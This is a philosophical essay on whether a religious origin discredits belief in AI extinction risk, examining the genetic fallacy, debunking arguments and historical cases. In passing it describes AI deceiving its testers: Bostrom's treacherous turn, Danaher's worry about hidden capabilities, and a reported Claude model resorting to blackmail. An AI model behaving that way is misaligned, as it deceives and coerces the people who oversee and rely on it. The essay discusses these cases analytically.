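# Does a religious origin count against belief in AI risk? Debunking arguments and the genetic fallacy

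## The charge that AI-risk belief is religious, and the reply that the charge is a fallacy

AI-risk belief is the belief that advanced artificial intelligence carries a substantial chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control. Some of the scientists who built the technology hold it, including Geoffrey Hinton. Some critics answer that it is a religious belief in technical language, an old story about the end of the world with a machine in place of God. They argue that people should trust it less because it resembles religion, descends from religion or serves the same function as religion. This report calls this argument the religion critique. The usual reply is that the critics commit the genetic fallacy, which means treating the origin of a claim as settling its truth when the origin has no bearing on it.

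The dispute conflates three questions: whether AI-risk belief is true, whether a particular person who holds it has good grounds for it, and whether the fact that other people hold it, including experts, is evidence for someone who has never looked into the matter. A religious origin could matter a good deal to a person's grounds, or to the weight of expert opinion, without being evidence about what AI will do.

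### The belief in dispute

People on both sides use the vocabulary loosely. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that writers switch between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" risk without saying whether they mean different things. Philosophers sometimes count a permanent collapse of civilisation, or a dystopia with no way out, as an existential catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues would reserve "existential" mainly for extinction, since that is what people arguing about AI mostly have in mind. AI-risk belief as defined above is slightly wider, because it includes a world where people survive but never regain control.

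They also separate two routes to extinction. In the first, people use AI to do the damage, by accident or on purpose, for instance by designing a pathogen. In the second, the AI pursues goals that conflict with human survival. The argument for this second route goes roughly as follows. Nobody can specify exactly what people want from an AI. Staying switched on and acquiring resources will help a system achieve nearly any goal it ends up with. If the system can also improve its own abilities, it may become more capable than the people who would correct it, and resist them when they try. Critics who bring up religion nearly always mean this second route, since few people see a likeness between the Book of Revelation and a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen.

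People confuse belief in AI risk with two related beliefs: that a Singularity is coming, in which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and rapidly pulls further ahead, and that such machines will abolish scarcity and death. A person can think that AI might well kill everyone and still regard the promised utopia as a fantasy. Believing that there is a "substantial chance" of catastrophe is also far from believing that doom is certain.

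### Four critics

In *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying* (2026), Russell Johnson, a scholar of religion at the University of Chicago, compares predictions of AI catastrophe with Christian end-times prophecy. He begins with an Arthur C. Clarke story in which the world's telephone network wakes up and destroys humanity. One character predicts the trouble "with a certain grim satisfaction". The philosopher Jerry Walls used the same phrase to describe how Christian dispensationalists, who expect the end times to follow a biblical timetable, react when events seem to confirm their beliefs. Johnson argues that talk of the end reassures some believers because it testifies to God's power and they are on God's side. He argues that talk of AI killing everyone likewise advertises how powerful AI is, and quotes Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, two critics of AI hype: "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster."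 He also notes that both kinds of prophecy make survival conditional, on faithfulness to God in one case and on developers aligning AI with human values in the other.

The "if" seems unimportant, since every warning worth giving has one, including a doctor's warning about smoking. Johnson's point about satisfaction is more interesting, but he offers it as an observation about how doomsaying affects people, and he never argues that AI is safe. He advises attending to the harms that existing AI does to the environment, employment and public information.

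The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) is much harsher in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He calls the believers' position non-scientific and challenges its testability, asking, "What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also argues that AI is mathematics and code, is not alive and so cannot want to kill anyone, and he calls the idea that it might develop such a motive a "superstitious handwave". He then declares that AI risk has become a cult, with "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult". Millenarianism is the expectation of a total transformation of society, usually through disaster, and Andreessen makes his case by inserting AI terms in brackets into Wikipedia's definition. This is more than name-calling, because he also uses the cult to explain what causes the belief. Believers sound extreme, he writes, because "they've whipped themselves into a frenzy", not because they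 know something that would make their extremism logical.

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, makes a more careful argument and concludes that the movement should rank climate change above AI alignment. Its author, a student of philosophy and religious studies, argues that people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so anyone who predicts it now must show why this prediction is different. The author thinks climate scientists can do this but AI researchers can't. Of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all correctly projected warming and 10 got the amount about right. AI researchers have over-promised since the 1950s, and the sudden break in history that they foresee parallels Christian accounts of the end. The author is 95% sure of the parallel but unsure how far it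 should lower anyone's confidence, and accepts that AI is a real risk.

Readers objected in the comments. One, who works on climate, pointed out that environmentalism also has an apocalyptic streak. Another asked whether the scientist who proposed the greenhouse effect in 1824, long before anyone had measured warming, was more a prophet than a scientist. A third said that recent forecasts of AI progress had been too cautious, and the author conceded that this made AI risk somewhat more credible. Events since then have strengthened the third objection.

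Ruby Thelot's essay for the Social Science Research Council, *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), describes a six-step pattern in millenarian stories. The world is soiled, a prophecy comes, a time of tribulation follows, humanity's survival is in doubt, a god or other higher power intervenes, and utopia arrives. Thelot matches each step to AI, with the researcher who solves alignment as the saviour. Thelot infers from these similarities that policymakers should give warnings about AI risk less weight, and that the warnings are mainly of interest as a symptom of "repressed ancient anxieties".

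This is the plainest statement of the religion critique among the four, but it reaches its conclusion too quickly. Mostly AI's optimists believe in the soiled state and the utopia, so the full pattern fits only if one combines the views of two groups that disagree. The pattern is also very loose. As a secular example of the intervention, Thelot mentions scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Asteroids do hit the Earth, so an accurate warning about one would fit the pattern well.

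### Resemblance, descent and function

"It is a religion" can mean that AI-risk belief has the same structure as a religious belief (resemblance), that it has religious ancestors (descent), or that it meets a need that religion also meets (function). The critics move freely between these meanings. Thelot's six steps are about resemblance, and the "repressed ancient anxieties" are about function. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* adds descent to resemblance, drawing on historical work that connects writing about AI with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic traditions. Johnson argues from resemblance and function but not descent.

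Descent is straightforwardly a claim about where an idea came from. Historians would have to settle whether it is true, and the answer may differ for different parts of the idea.

Showing that a belief meets a need explains its origin only if the person believes it because of that need. A woman may take great comfort in believing that her cancer is in remission, but she believes it because of a scan. The same prediction can also meet different needs in different people. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) suggests that some people enjoy predictions of climate breakdown, much as others enjoyed the Mayan prophecy without really believing it. Climate scientists who predict catastrophe, by contrast, hold their evidence to a high standard and are anxious about the future, and some decide not to have children. So if Johnson is right that doomsaying gratifies some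 people, he would still have to examine other believers separately.

Saying that AI-risk belief resembles religion is not a claim about its origin, since things can look alike and have separate histories, as sharks and dolphins do. A critic can treat the resemblance as a clue that the belief descends from religion or serves the same function, but then has to establish one of those. A critic can also argue by induction, as *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* does, that predictions of this type have failed and so we should expect this one to fail. The induction may be bad if the type is poorly defined, but it isn't a genetic fallacy, because it doesn't rely on where the belief came from.

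### The reply in its simplest form

The essayist Alan Jacobs makes this reply in his annotations to Andreessen's essay. When someone has asked whether AI will kill us all, he argues, to shout that the other side is in a cult "is not to respond to the question at all". Jacobs himself sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, and he objects only that Andreessen has given no rational answer to the claim.

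The same reasoning appears in an older thread on the forum LessWrong, *Link Charlie Stross Federov's Rapture*, about the suggestion that transhumanism, the project of overcoming human limits through technology, has roots in the Russian religious thinker Nikolai Fedorov. One commenter answered that the roots matter only if today's transhumanists share some of Fedorov's wrong beliefs. Transhumanism itself cannot count as one of these, since whether it is wrong is what is in dispute. Another commenter, who described himself as less sympathetic to transhumanism, still called the argument guilt by association.

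The first commenter's condition is worth keeping. If somebody could show that the case for AI risk depends on a premise that only a religious tradition ever supported, the history would help critics find that premise, and their objection would then be to the premise itself.

### Comparisons with religion that attack the reasoning

Some writers compare AI-risk belief with religion and argue nothing from its origin. The reply just described does not touch them.

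Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, distinguish three possible bases for believing in things that are "weighty and unseen", such as God or the Singularity. Rationalists require a proof or an argument, empiricists require direct perception of the thing, and fideists hold that one ought to believe without evidence, or even against it. The Bringsjords reject the abstract arguments that the Singularity will come within about a century. They add that what we can perceive counts against it, for example that a sharp toddler is far better at conversation than any machine. They conclude that the belief is fideistic. They doubt that fideism is respectable in religion and think it is out of place in science and engineering.

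The toddler example no longer supports their charge, now that machines converse fluently with millions of people a day. The rest of the charge depends on whether the arguments for the Singularity are any good, since moderate rationalism in their scheme requires only an "evident" argument, not a proof. The charge also targets belief in the Singularity, which is related to belief in AI risk but distinct from it. Someone can think a Singularity this century is unlikely and still find the remaining chance alarming. But the charge is a legitimate kind of objection, because it says that believers lack adequate support for their view, and they can answer it only by providing some.

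Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, makes a more detailed comparison, starting from the problem of evil: a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not permit pointless suffering, yet the world seems to contain plenty. The philosopher William Rowe's well-known example is a deer that suffers unseen in a forest fire. Sceptical theists agree that such suffering looks pointless, but deny that this justifies concluding that it is, because human minds are limited and God may have reasons we cannot understand.

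Danaher finds the same move in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk. Bostrom argues that good behaviour in a closed test environment, however long it lasts, does not show that an AI has good intentions and is safe to release. A sufficiently intelligent AI with unfriendly goals would see that it was being tested and behave well until nobody could stop it. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. Like the sceptical theist, he appeals to a superior mind whose plans we cannot follow, but he does so to block an inference from apparent benevolence rather than from apparent evil.

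Critics of sceptical theism argue that someone who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death ought to help at once, but a sceptical theist cannot rule out that the suffering serves some greater good. Danaher looks for a similar problem in the case of AI. If a machine can hide its abilities, one may be hiding them already; his examples in 2015 were Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson. He sees two possible conclusions. Perhaps this suspicion is absurd, in which case Bostrom should give up or revise the treacherous turn, and testing keeps its value. Or perhaps Bostrom is right about what a superintelligence could do, and people should be more frightened than he is, to the point of shutting down AI research. Danaher finds a reason to take the second option more seriously for machines than for God. Theists hold that God made everything, so everything we observe is some evidence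 about him, while a few tests of a confined machine reveal much less about it.

He distinguishes this from ridiculing AI doomsayers as quaintly religious. He says he writes from sympathy and wants to "debug" their argument. Where Bostrom got the idea of the treacherous turn is irrelevant to whether it proves too much.

Ten years later, three founders of the AI company Mechanize argued the sceptical half of Danaher's dilemma, apparently without knowing it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who hold that friendly behaviour in today's AI is poor evidence about its motives. Barnett and his co-authors object that, by the same reasoning, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. They call the book's method "more theology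 than science" because it is untestable, concerns idealised and immensely powerful beings, and proceeds by parable and long chains of abstract reasoning. They add that it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares simply as religious leaders.

Barnett and colleagues' charge of untestability is hard to reconcile with another part of their essay. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of AI misconduct, such as a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, as signs of alien drives, and Barnett and colleagues answer that such conduct looks distinctly human. If observations can favour one theory of AI motives over the other, the theories are to some extent testable. This dispute is about evidence, and both sides can conduct it without mentioning anyone's religious background.

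### Causes, reasons and defeaters

To see how much the genetic-fallacy reply achieves against the religion critique proper, one needs three distinctions from the theory of knowledge.

A belief has causes, which explain why someone holds it, and may have reasons, which count in favour of its being true. Suppose a man thinks his neighbour's dog is dangerous. The cause may be that a different dog bit him when he was six. A reason would be that this dog has bitten two postmen. The same fact can be both a cause and a reason, as it would be if he had formed his belief by seeing the dog bite the postmen.

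People who believe in AI risk give reasons for it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyzes chains of reasoning that language models extracted from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the AI-safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology and agree that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how fast the capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Koçak and colleagues also warn that the reasons people give may not be the ones that produced their opinions. A critic can therefore grant that believers have arguments and still maintain that something else persuaded them. The same suspicion applies to everyone, and it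 is easy to raise about a venture capitalist with money in AI.

Whether a belief is true is also a separate question from whether it is justified. Suppose a woman expects rain because of her horoscope, and it rains. Her belief was true, but she had no good grounds for it. Her brother, who relied on a careful forecast of dry weather, was justified but wrong. The Bringsjords' charge of fideism is about justification, so it would stand even if the Singularity arrived when predicted.

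The remaining distinction is between two ways that new information can count against a belief. A father takes his daughter's temperature and reads 39 degrees. Then he notices that the thermometer has been lying on a radiator. This discovery is an undermining defeater, because it removes the support the reading gave without showing that she is well. If a second, reliable thermometer reads 36.8, he has a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that she has no fever. If he knows only about the radiator, he should feel her forehead or find another thermometer before deciding whether to call the doctor or send her to school.

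A religious origin could at most be a reason to trust AI-risk belief less. No fact about where the belief came from, or about the comfort it gives, is evidence that AI is safe. Andreessen therefore cannot infer that AI will not destroy the world from his claim that the belief is cultish, and has to rely on his argument that software wants nothing. The genetic-fallacy reply is correct against anyone who infers safety from the belief's origin. It is much weaker against the claim that people should trust the belief less, because a broken instrument is a good reason to stop trusting its reading.

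To support that claim, a critic needs a causal premise about what explains the belief and an epistemic premise that this cause does not track the truth. Philosophers call this kind of argument a debunking argument. The frenzy Andreessen describes and the anxieties Thelot describes are candidates for the causal premise, though neither writer offers much evidence that they explain what believers think. For the epistemic premise, the critics mostly point to the long history of failed predictions of apocalypse; Thelot cites a list of more than 200 predicted dates. Those failures discredit whatever process produced the predictions, so they count against a warning about AI only if it came from the same process or one with the same faults.

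## The genetic fallacy and sound reasoning from origins

The term "genetic fallacy" is about a hundred years old, and logicians have never quite agreed on what it covers. In 1926 the philosopher Mortimer Adler reviewed Will Durant's *The Story of Philosophy*, a popular book about the great philosophers, and complained that Durant was guilty throughout of "the fallacy of genetic interpretation", which he described as "the substitution of psychology for logic". Reference books usually credit the present name to a 1934 textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. According to *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement 2002), the term at first meant confusing the logical structure of a scientific theory with the history of how people arrived at it. Nagel still saw some use in studying origins. In *Nagel's Lectures on Dewey's Logic* he mentions that people had reproached the philosopher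 John Dewey for confusing genesis with validity, and adds that much can be said for Dewey's approach as a fruitful method.

Hans Reichenbach gave the distinction between discovery and justification its standard form in 1938. The "context of discovery" is how a scientist comes to think of a theory, which psychologists and historians study. The "context of justification" is how the facts support the theory once the scientist has set out the argument in public. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon's similar definition of the genetic fallacy as the error of treating something from the context of discovery as if it belonged to the context of justification.

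Ward also reports a suggestion that Reichenbach cared about this because the Nazis had driven him out of his post in Berlin and some German physicists were attacking relativity as "Jewish physics". If a theory's validity doesn't depend on who proposes it, there can be no such thing as Jewish or Aryan science.

Although it is worth distinguishing the cause of a belief from the reasons for it, a cause can also be a reason, as when a man believes a dog is dangerous because he saw it bite postmen. Klement points out that some textbooks apply the term "genetic fallacy" only to attempts to discredit a belief by its origin, yet explain the fallacy by saying that origins are irrelevant. That explanation would also rule out supporting a belief by its origin. Taken literally, it would mean that no one could cite Geoffrey Hinton in support of AI-risk belief, since "one of the field's pioneers believes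 it" is also an argument from a belief's source.

### Bulverism

In 1941 C. S. Lewis described a close relative of the genetic fallacy, which he called Bulverism after an imaginary character, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father correctly maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he never has to refute his opponents, because he can assume they are wrong and explain how they came to be so foolish. According to the John Locke Foundation's *That's Not an Argument* (2019), Lewis was thinking of the Freudians and Marxists of his day.

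Lewis wanted people to check whether a belief is wrong before explaining why someone holds it. Suppose a man does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance at the bank. Someone has to check his arithmetic to find out whether this is wishful thinking, because studying his psychology can't settle it. If the arithmetic is wrong, his wishes may help explain the mistake.

Andreessen mostly follows Lewis's order, since he argues that software can't want anything before he calls the believers a cult, though this doesn't show that his argument is good. Thelot is closer to Bulver, because the essay uses the six-step pattern as a reason to give the warnings less weight without first pointing out a mistake in them.

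But Lewis chose a case in which anyone can check the answer in ten minutes. Nobody can settle the risk from AI that way, and most people who have to form an opinion about it cannot follow all the technical arguments. If the man with the bank balance asks for a loan but refuses to show his accounts, the bank manager can reasonably consider his motives when deciding how far to rely on his word, even though they are not evidence of what the balance is. If she had to show that he was wrong before explaining his belief, as Lewis demands, she could not do this. Nor could the father in the earlier example distrust the thermometer on the radiator until he had shown that his daughter was well.

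### Klement's five arguments from origins

Klement asks which arguments from the origin of a belief to its truth or falsity actually work. He finds five basic forms:

1. The fact itself caused the belief. A woman believes that the cat is on the mat, and the cat's being there is part of what made her believe it. So her belief is true.
2. A reliable process produced the belief, meaning a process that yields true beliefs much more often than false ones. She looked at the cat from a few feet away in daylight, with good eyesight. So her belief is probably true.
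3. A contrary fact caused the belief. Someone has arranged mirrors so that a cat under the mat appears to be on top of it, and the cat's being underneath is what makes her think it is on top. So her belief is false.
4. An anti-reliable process produced the belief, meaning one that yields false beliefs much more often than true ones. A teenager is determined to believe the opposite of whatever his parents believe. So what he believes is probably false, at least if his parents are sensible.
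5. Some other fact caused the belief, and that fact makes the belief likely to be true. A sailor expects a storm because the air pressure has dropped, and a drop in pressure makes a storm likely. (The sailor is not Klement's example.) So there will probably be a storm.

The argument that a belief is true because the fact itself caused it is deductively valid but close to circular, because we can't know that the cat caused the belief unless we already know where the cat is. It also can't support forecasts, since a catastrophe in 2040 can't have caused anyone's belief in 2026. The origin of AI-risk belief can therefore count in its favour only in the way the origin of the sailor's belief does, through present facts that make a catastrophe likely.

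Klement's main finding is that showing a belief came from a reliable source is a good way to support it, but showing that it came from an unreliable source is a poor way to refute it. His example of an unreliable source is the magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and so is right about half the time. Someone who discovers that a friend got a belief from the toy has learned that the friend may have no justification for it, but not whether it is false. To conclude that the belief is false, she would need to know that it came from a source that is wrong more often than right, and Klement thinks such sources are rare.

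One can make this more exact with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Here the evidence is that a certain source endorses a claim:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{endorsed})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{endorsed})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{endorsed} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{endorsed} \mid \text{false})}$$

The last fraction is the probability that the source endorses the claim if the claim is true, divided by the probability that it endorses the claim if the claim is false. For a good witness the fraction is well above 1. For the eight-ball it is exactly 1, so its answer leaves the odds where they were, whether or not they were even. If the eight-ball's answer is that a meteorite will hit the house tonight, the claim is almost certainly false, but only because meteorites hardly ever hit houses. It was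 just as improbable before the eight-ball gave its answer.

Klement's own account blurs this a little. He suggests that trusting an astrologer's very detailed predictions might be anti-reliable, since nearly all of them will turn out false. But very detailed predictions about a person's life nearly always turn out false, whoever makes them. Unless the astrologer tends to pick false ones, her endorsement doesn't change how probable each prediction is, so a process can have a terrible record without being evidence against what it produces.

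To conclude from its religious origin alone that belief in AI risk is false, a critic would have to show either that AI's safety causes people to fear it, which nobody maintains, or that apocalyptic religion is anti-reliable. The long list of failed dates that Thelot cites gives the second claim some support, but those predictions resemble the astrologer's. Anyone who names a year for the end of the world will nearly always be wrong, because the world is very unlikely to end in any particular year, and there is no sign that prophets pick wrong years more often than chance would.

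Suppose a woman realises that her belief in AI risk came entirely from an apocalyptic tradition. She should go back to whatever probability the rest of her evidence supports. If she thinks there is very little other evidence, that probability may be tiny, and the effect on her will look much like a refutation. But her new probability will depend on her opinion about the evidence on AI, so a friend who makes the same discovery about himself but knows of better evidence should reach a different one.

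Klement also discusses arguments that treat the existence of a belief as evidence that it is true. It is fair to answer these arguments by offering a rival explanation of why people hold the belief.

### Yudkowsky's rule and his own beliefs

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about the fallacy in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), long before he co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He begins by finding the whole idea strange. We trust a move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue because of how the program arrived at it, since we can't search the possible continuations ourselves. He asks what could make any belief trustworthy except the reliability of the process behind it.

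He answers that a belief's original cause is different from its present justification, by which he means everything now known that counts for or against it. A belief can start badly and acquire good support later. So it is fair to accuse a critic of the genetic fallacy when a belief has justifications beyond its origin and the critic treats the origin as settling the matter. He gives the stock example "Flight is a religious idea, so the Wright Brothers must be liars", which ignores the evidence of their aeroplane.

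Yudkowsky thinks that when the evidence is less clear-cut than an aeroplane, people need to consider where an idea came from. He thinks they should give experts more credence than amateurs and distrust people with bad motives who can offer only their own authority. He calls this correct use of origins "the genetic heuristic", a name that a reader, Hal Finney, suggested in the comments.

He also advises people who lose confidence in one of their sources. Ideas are hard to dislodge, and once people have one they find support for it everywhere. He describes people who grew up believing that God wrote the Bible, later decided that he didn't, and still find it full of indispensable moral wisdom. They should doubt whatever they first believed because the Bible said it, and be extremely suspicious if all of those beliefs seem to survive. But they shouldn't just adopt the opposite beliefs, because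 a discredited book isn't evidence against what it says either.

The essay's rule applies to its author, though the essay is not about AI. As a teenager in the 1990s, Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity to come as soon as possible, and he assumed that a superintelligent machine would be good because it would be so intelligent. He later concluded that this was a terrible mistake, and his work on AI risk grew out of that conclusion. But he kept other ideas from the same period, such as the idea that machine intelligence could pass the human level very quickly and would then have overwhelming power. These ideas came from a way of thinking that he partly rejected, so under his own rule he should be extremely suspicious of them.

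He may well have been. A person works through this kind of suspicion in private, and can end up keeping the idea. A useful test is to ask how convincing each inherited idea would be to someone who met it for the first time today. The answers will differ. Experimenters can investigate whether AI systems deceive the people testing them, and anyone can read the results. How fast a machine would improve itself beyond the human level is more a matter of argument and extrapolation, so an old enthusiasm can have more influence on what someone believes about it. The same test would suit readers who got their ideas about AI from Yudkowsky and have since stopped trusting him. It would also suit anyone who grew up with talk of the end times, left it behind, and now finds every prediction of disaster ridiculous, since that reaction also comes from their upbringing, as a rejection of it.

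### Boudry's case against the fallacy

Maarten Boudry, a philosopher of science, thinks the concept of a genetic fallacy does more harm than good. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry used this to argue against bans in other countries. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, Boudry (2021) agrees that the industry's argument was bad, but denies that arguments from origins are flawed in form. In his view, this one fails because there is overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful, which researchers would have found even if the Nazi party had never existed.

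Boudry thinks a belief's origin can severely undermine it when there is no independent evidence for the belief. At a Ouija séance, people rest their hands on a glass, which slides from letter to letter and spells out messages, apparently from the dead. Psychologists have discovered that the participants move the glass themselves, through tiny muscle movements they don't notice. Boudry asks whether anybody would seriously maintain that this leaves belief in the ghosts as credible as before. His other example is a friend who says the CIA is tapping his phone and turns out to suffer from persecutory delusions. He thinks religious belief is in the same position as belief in the ghosts, because its psychological causes are what the philosopher Guy Kahane calls an off-track process.

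The Friesian School's *Forms of the Genetic Fallacy* takes the strict view Boudry is attacking, that the origin of a proposition has no bearing on its truth. A reader of Boudry's essay similarly objected that he conflates whether a belief is true with whether the believer is reasoning well.

The objection has some force, but Bayes' rule shows why Boudry's examples still hold. The moving glass was the evidence for ghosts. Once it has another explanation, the odds of ghosts return to what they were before the séance, which for most people were very low. Likewise, the friend's delusions remove the reason for thinking he differs from his neighbour, so a tap on his phone is just as likely as one on his neighbour's. If he were a foreign diplomat, learning of his illness would be a much poorer reason for dismissing his suspicion.

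Boudry is therefore closer to Klement than his title suggests. He differs more from Yudkowsky, over how strong the independent support has to be. Boudry says the causal history is irrelevant only if the justification is "rock-solid", as it is for the link between smoking and cancer. One of Yudkowsky's rules of thumb gives technical arguments priority wherever they exist, which is a far lower standard and favors people who have many technical arguments. But elsewhere in the essay he says that origins matter until the evidence is clear-cut, and that seems the better statement of his view.

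Belief in AI risk has much more support than a belief taken from a Ouija board and much less than the link between smoking and cancer. So on either man's account, its origin deserves some weight. A critic who starts from the religious origin still has to assess the arguments about AI to know how much, because that depends on how good the belief's other support is.

*Argument Evaluation in Philosophy* (2019) proposes that when philosophers accuse each other of the genetic fallacy, it may be better to see the accusation as strategic manoeuvring within a debate. A defender of AI-risk belief who only accuses the critic of the fallacy has given no more reason to believe in the risk than the critic gave to doubt it.

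History may also be useful without showing that a claim is false or unsupported. *History and the Critique of Social Concepts* argues that many genealogical arguments do commit the genetic fallacy, but that a genealogy can be a good way to criticise a concept. A critic using this approach might say that "superintelligence" combines abilities that only ever belonged together in a god, and that people should separate them before asking how likely each one is. This criticism would contribute to the debate about AI even if every warning turned out to be right.

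### Kekulé, Lemaître and Velikovsky

The standard example of a harmless origin comes from chemistry. In 1865 August Kekulé proposed that the six carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. Twenty-five years later he told an audience of chemists that the idea had come to him as he dozed by the fire. Rocke's *It Began with a Daydream* quotes his description of atoms twisting like snakes until one of them "had seized its own tail". The Linda Hall Library's *August Kekulé* reports that some people suspect he told the story to strengthen his claim to have thought of the ring first, but that most historians see no reason to doubt it.

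By his own account, which Sutton also quotes, Kekulé woke up and spent the rest of the night working out the consequences of the hypothesis. Chemists could check these consequences. If the six carbon atoms form a symmetrical ring, attaching something to any one of them should produce the same compound, and chemists had only ever found one version of each compound with a single attachment. Two attachments can be on neighbouring atoms, on atoms with one other between them, or on opposite atoms, so there should be three versions, and chemists found three.

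Kekulé's former student Albert Ladenburg then spotted a problem with the alternating single and double bonds Kekulé had drawn round the ring. Two neighbouring attachments could have either kind of bond between them, which should give a fourth version, but nobody had ever found one. In 1872 Kekulé changed his theory so that the bonds continually swap places. In 1929 Kathleen Lonsdale used X-rays to show that the ring in a closely related compound is a flat hexagon. None of this depends on the dream about the snake. As Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* notes, the dream is evidence neither for the ring nor against it. A colleague who knew only about the dream would still have been right to ask for evidence.

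Georges Lemaître's case is closer to the dispute about AI, because the suspicion was about religion. Lemaître was a Belgian physicist and a Catholic priest. In 1927 he used Einstein's theory of gravity to describe an expanding universe and connected it with measurements of galaxies moving away from us. In 1931 he proposed that the expansion had started from a single "primeval atom". Einstein disliked this and, as Lemaître remembered it, told him that it suggested the creation too much. The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who favoured a universe without a beginning, also thought that the theory owed its appeal to religion. Pope Pius XII added to the suspicion in 1951 by welcoming the new cosmology as support for the doctrine of creation. This dismayed Lemaître, who insisted that his theory had nothing to do with religion.

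The suspicion had some basis. The typescript of Lemaître's 1931 letter to the journal *Nature* ends with a remark about God, which he crossed out before publication. Perhaps his faith made him readier than Einstein to consider a beginning. But he had offered equations and measurements that an atheist could check. In 1965 two radio astronomers in New Jersey, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, reported a faint microwave glow coming from every direction in the sky. A universe that began hot and dense should have left such a glow, and Hoyle's theory had no good explanation for it. The discovery, which did not depend on religion, vindicated the general idea of a dense beginning more than Lemaître's version of it, in which a giant cold atom splits apart.

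Immanuel Velikovsky, a psychiatrist, also had a theory about the heavens that drew on religion. In *Worlds in Collision* (1950), he argued that Jupiter had ejected Venus as a comet, which passed close to the Earth around 1500 BC and caused the plagues of Egypt and the parting of the sea described in Exodus. His main evidence was the Hebrew Bible and myths from around the world, which he read as eyewitness reports. An astronomer who objected that myths are a poor record of what planets do would be criticizing the theory's origin without committing the genetic fallacy, because Velikovsky had almost no other evidence.

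The myths Velikovsky relied on were weak evidence mainly because storytellers had reshaped them for reasons that had little to do with planets, not because they were religious. Astronomers do use ancient texts when the writers were recording what they saw in the sky. Chinese court astronomers, for example, recorded a new star in 1054, and its position and date fit the exploded star whose remains we see as the Crab Nebula. Velikovsky's admirers pointed out that he had correctly expected Venus to be hot. That was the right sort of support to look for, since it doesn't depend on the myths, but the planet's thick carbon dioxide atmosphere accounts for the heat. The weakness of the myths only left his theory unsupported, and astronomers needed the physics of planetary orbits to show that it was false.

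A suspect source therefore counts against a belief only to the extent that the evidence for the belief depends on it. One can test this by supposing the source worthless and seeing what evidence remains. Without Kekulé's dream or Lemaître's faith, all the evidence for their theories is still there, but without the myths Velikovsky has very little. Fallacy Files makes a related distinction between testimony and argument. A liar's testimony is worth little, but his character has no bearing on whether his argument is valid. A person who expects an AI catastrophe because it fits a prophecy is relying on the prophecy's testimony, but a person who first became interested because of the prophecy and now relies on experiments with AI systems is not.

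The test is harder to apply when the source has influenced which evidence people looked for. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined a drug company whose scientists work honestly to show that a new drug doesn't have a certain side effect. They are right, but because they set out to prove the drug safe, they never consider other side effects. Each result can be checked without trusting the company, but together the results give too favourable a picture of the drug. If people inclined to apocalyptic thinking did most of the early work on AI risk, the opposite bias could have arisen, with many sound arguments for danger and less effort spent finding arguments for safety. The remedy would be for people who expect AI to be safe to look for evidence too, and for each side to check what the other finds.

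## Evolutionary debunking of morality and the general form of the argument

Recent philosophical work on debunking arguments has mostly been about morality. Nearly everyone believes that parents should look after their children and that people should repay those who help them. The evolutionary explanation is that ancestors who felt this way left more descendants than those who didn't. Some philosophers think this explanation removes whatever support these beliefs had, and others think it doesn't weaken that support at all. Their dispute has made it much clearer what a debunking argument has to establish.

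Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the argument a general form that fits any subject:

1. *Causal premise.* X explains why S believes that p.
2. *Epistemic premise.* X is an off-track process.
3. *Conclusion.* S's belief that p is unjustified.

S is a person, p is a claim, and an off-track process is one whose results don't depend on what is true. The simplest example is deciding what to believe by flipping a coin. Some theories of knowledge count S's belief as justified while she has forgotten the coin flip, but no plausible theory counts it as justified once someone reminds her. The reminder is an undermining defeater, like learning that a thermometer she relied on was lying on a radiator.

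Most off-track processes are less random than a coin toss. Kahane mentions a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much. Discovering that a belief came from such a process is no reason to believe the opposite, which may have come from an off-track process too.

### Marx's skin disease

Kahane's main example is the speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a skin disease. Marx argued that capitalism alienates workers from their work and from one another, and he seems to have suffered from *hidradenitis suppurativa*, an agonising condition that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if his views did come from the disease, rejecting the theory of alienation for that reason would be the genetic fallacy.

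Kahane thinks the origin of a belief can remove its justification, but only under conditions that people who use debunking arguments tend to overlook.

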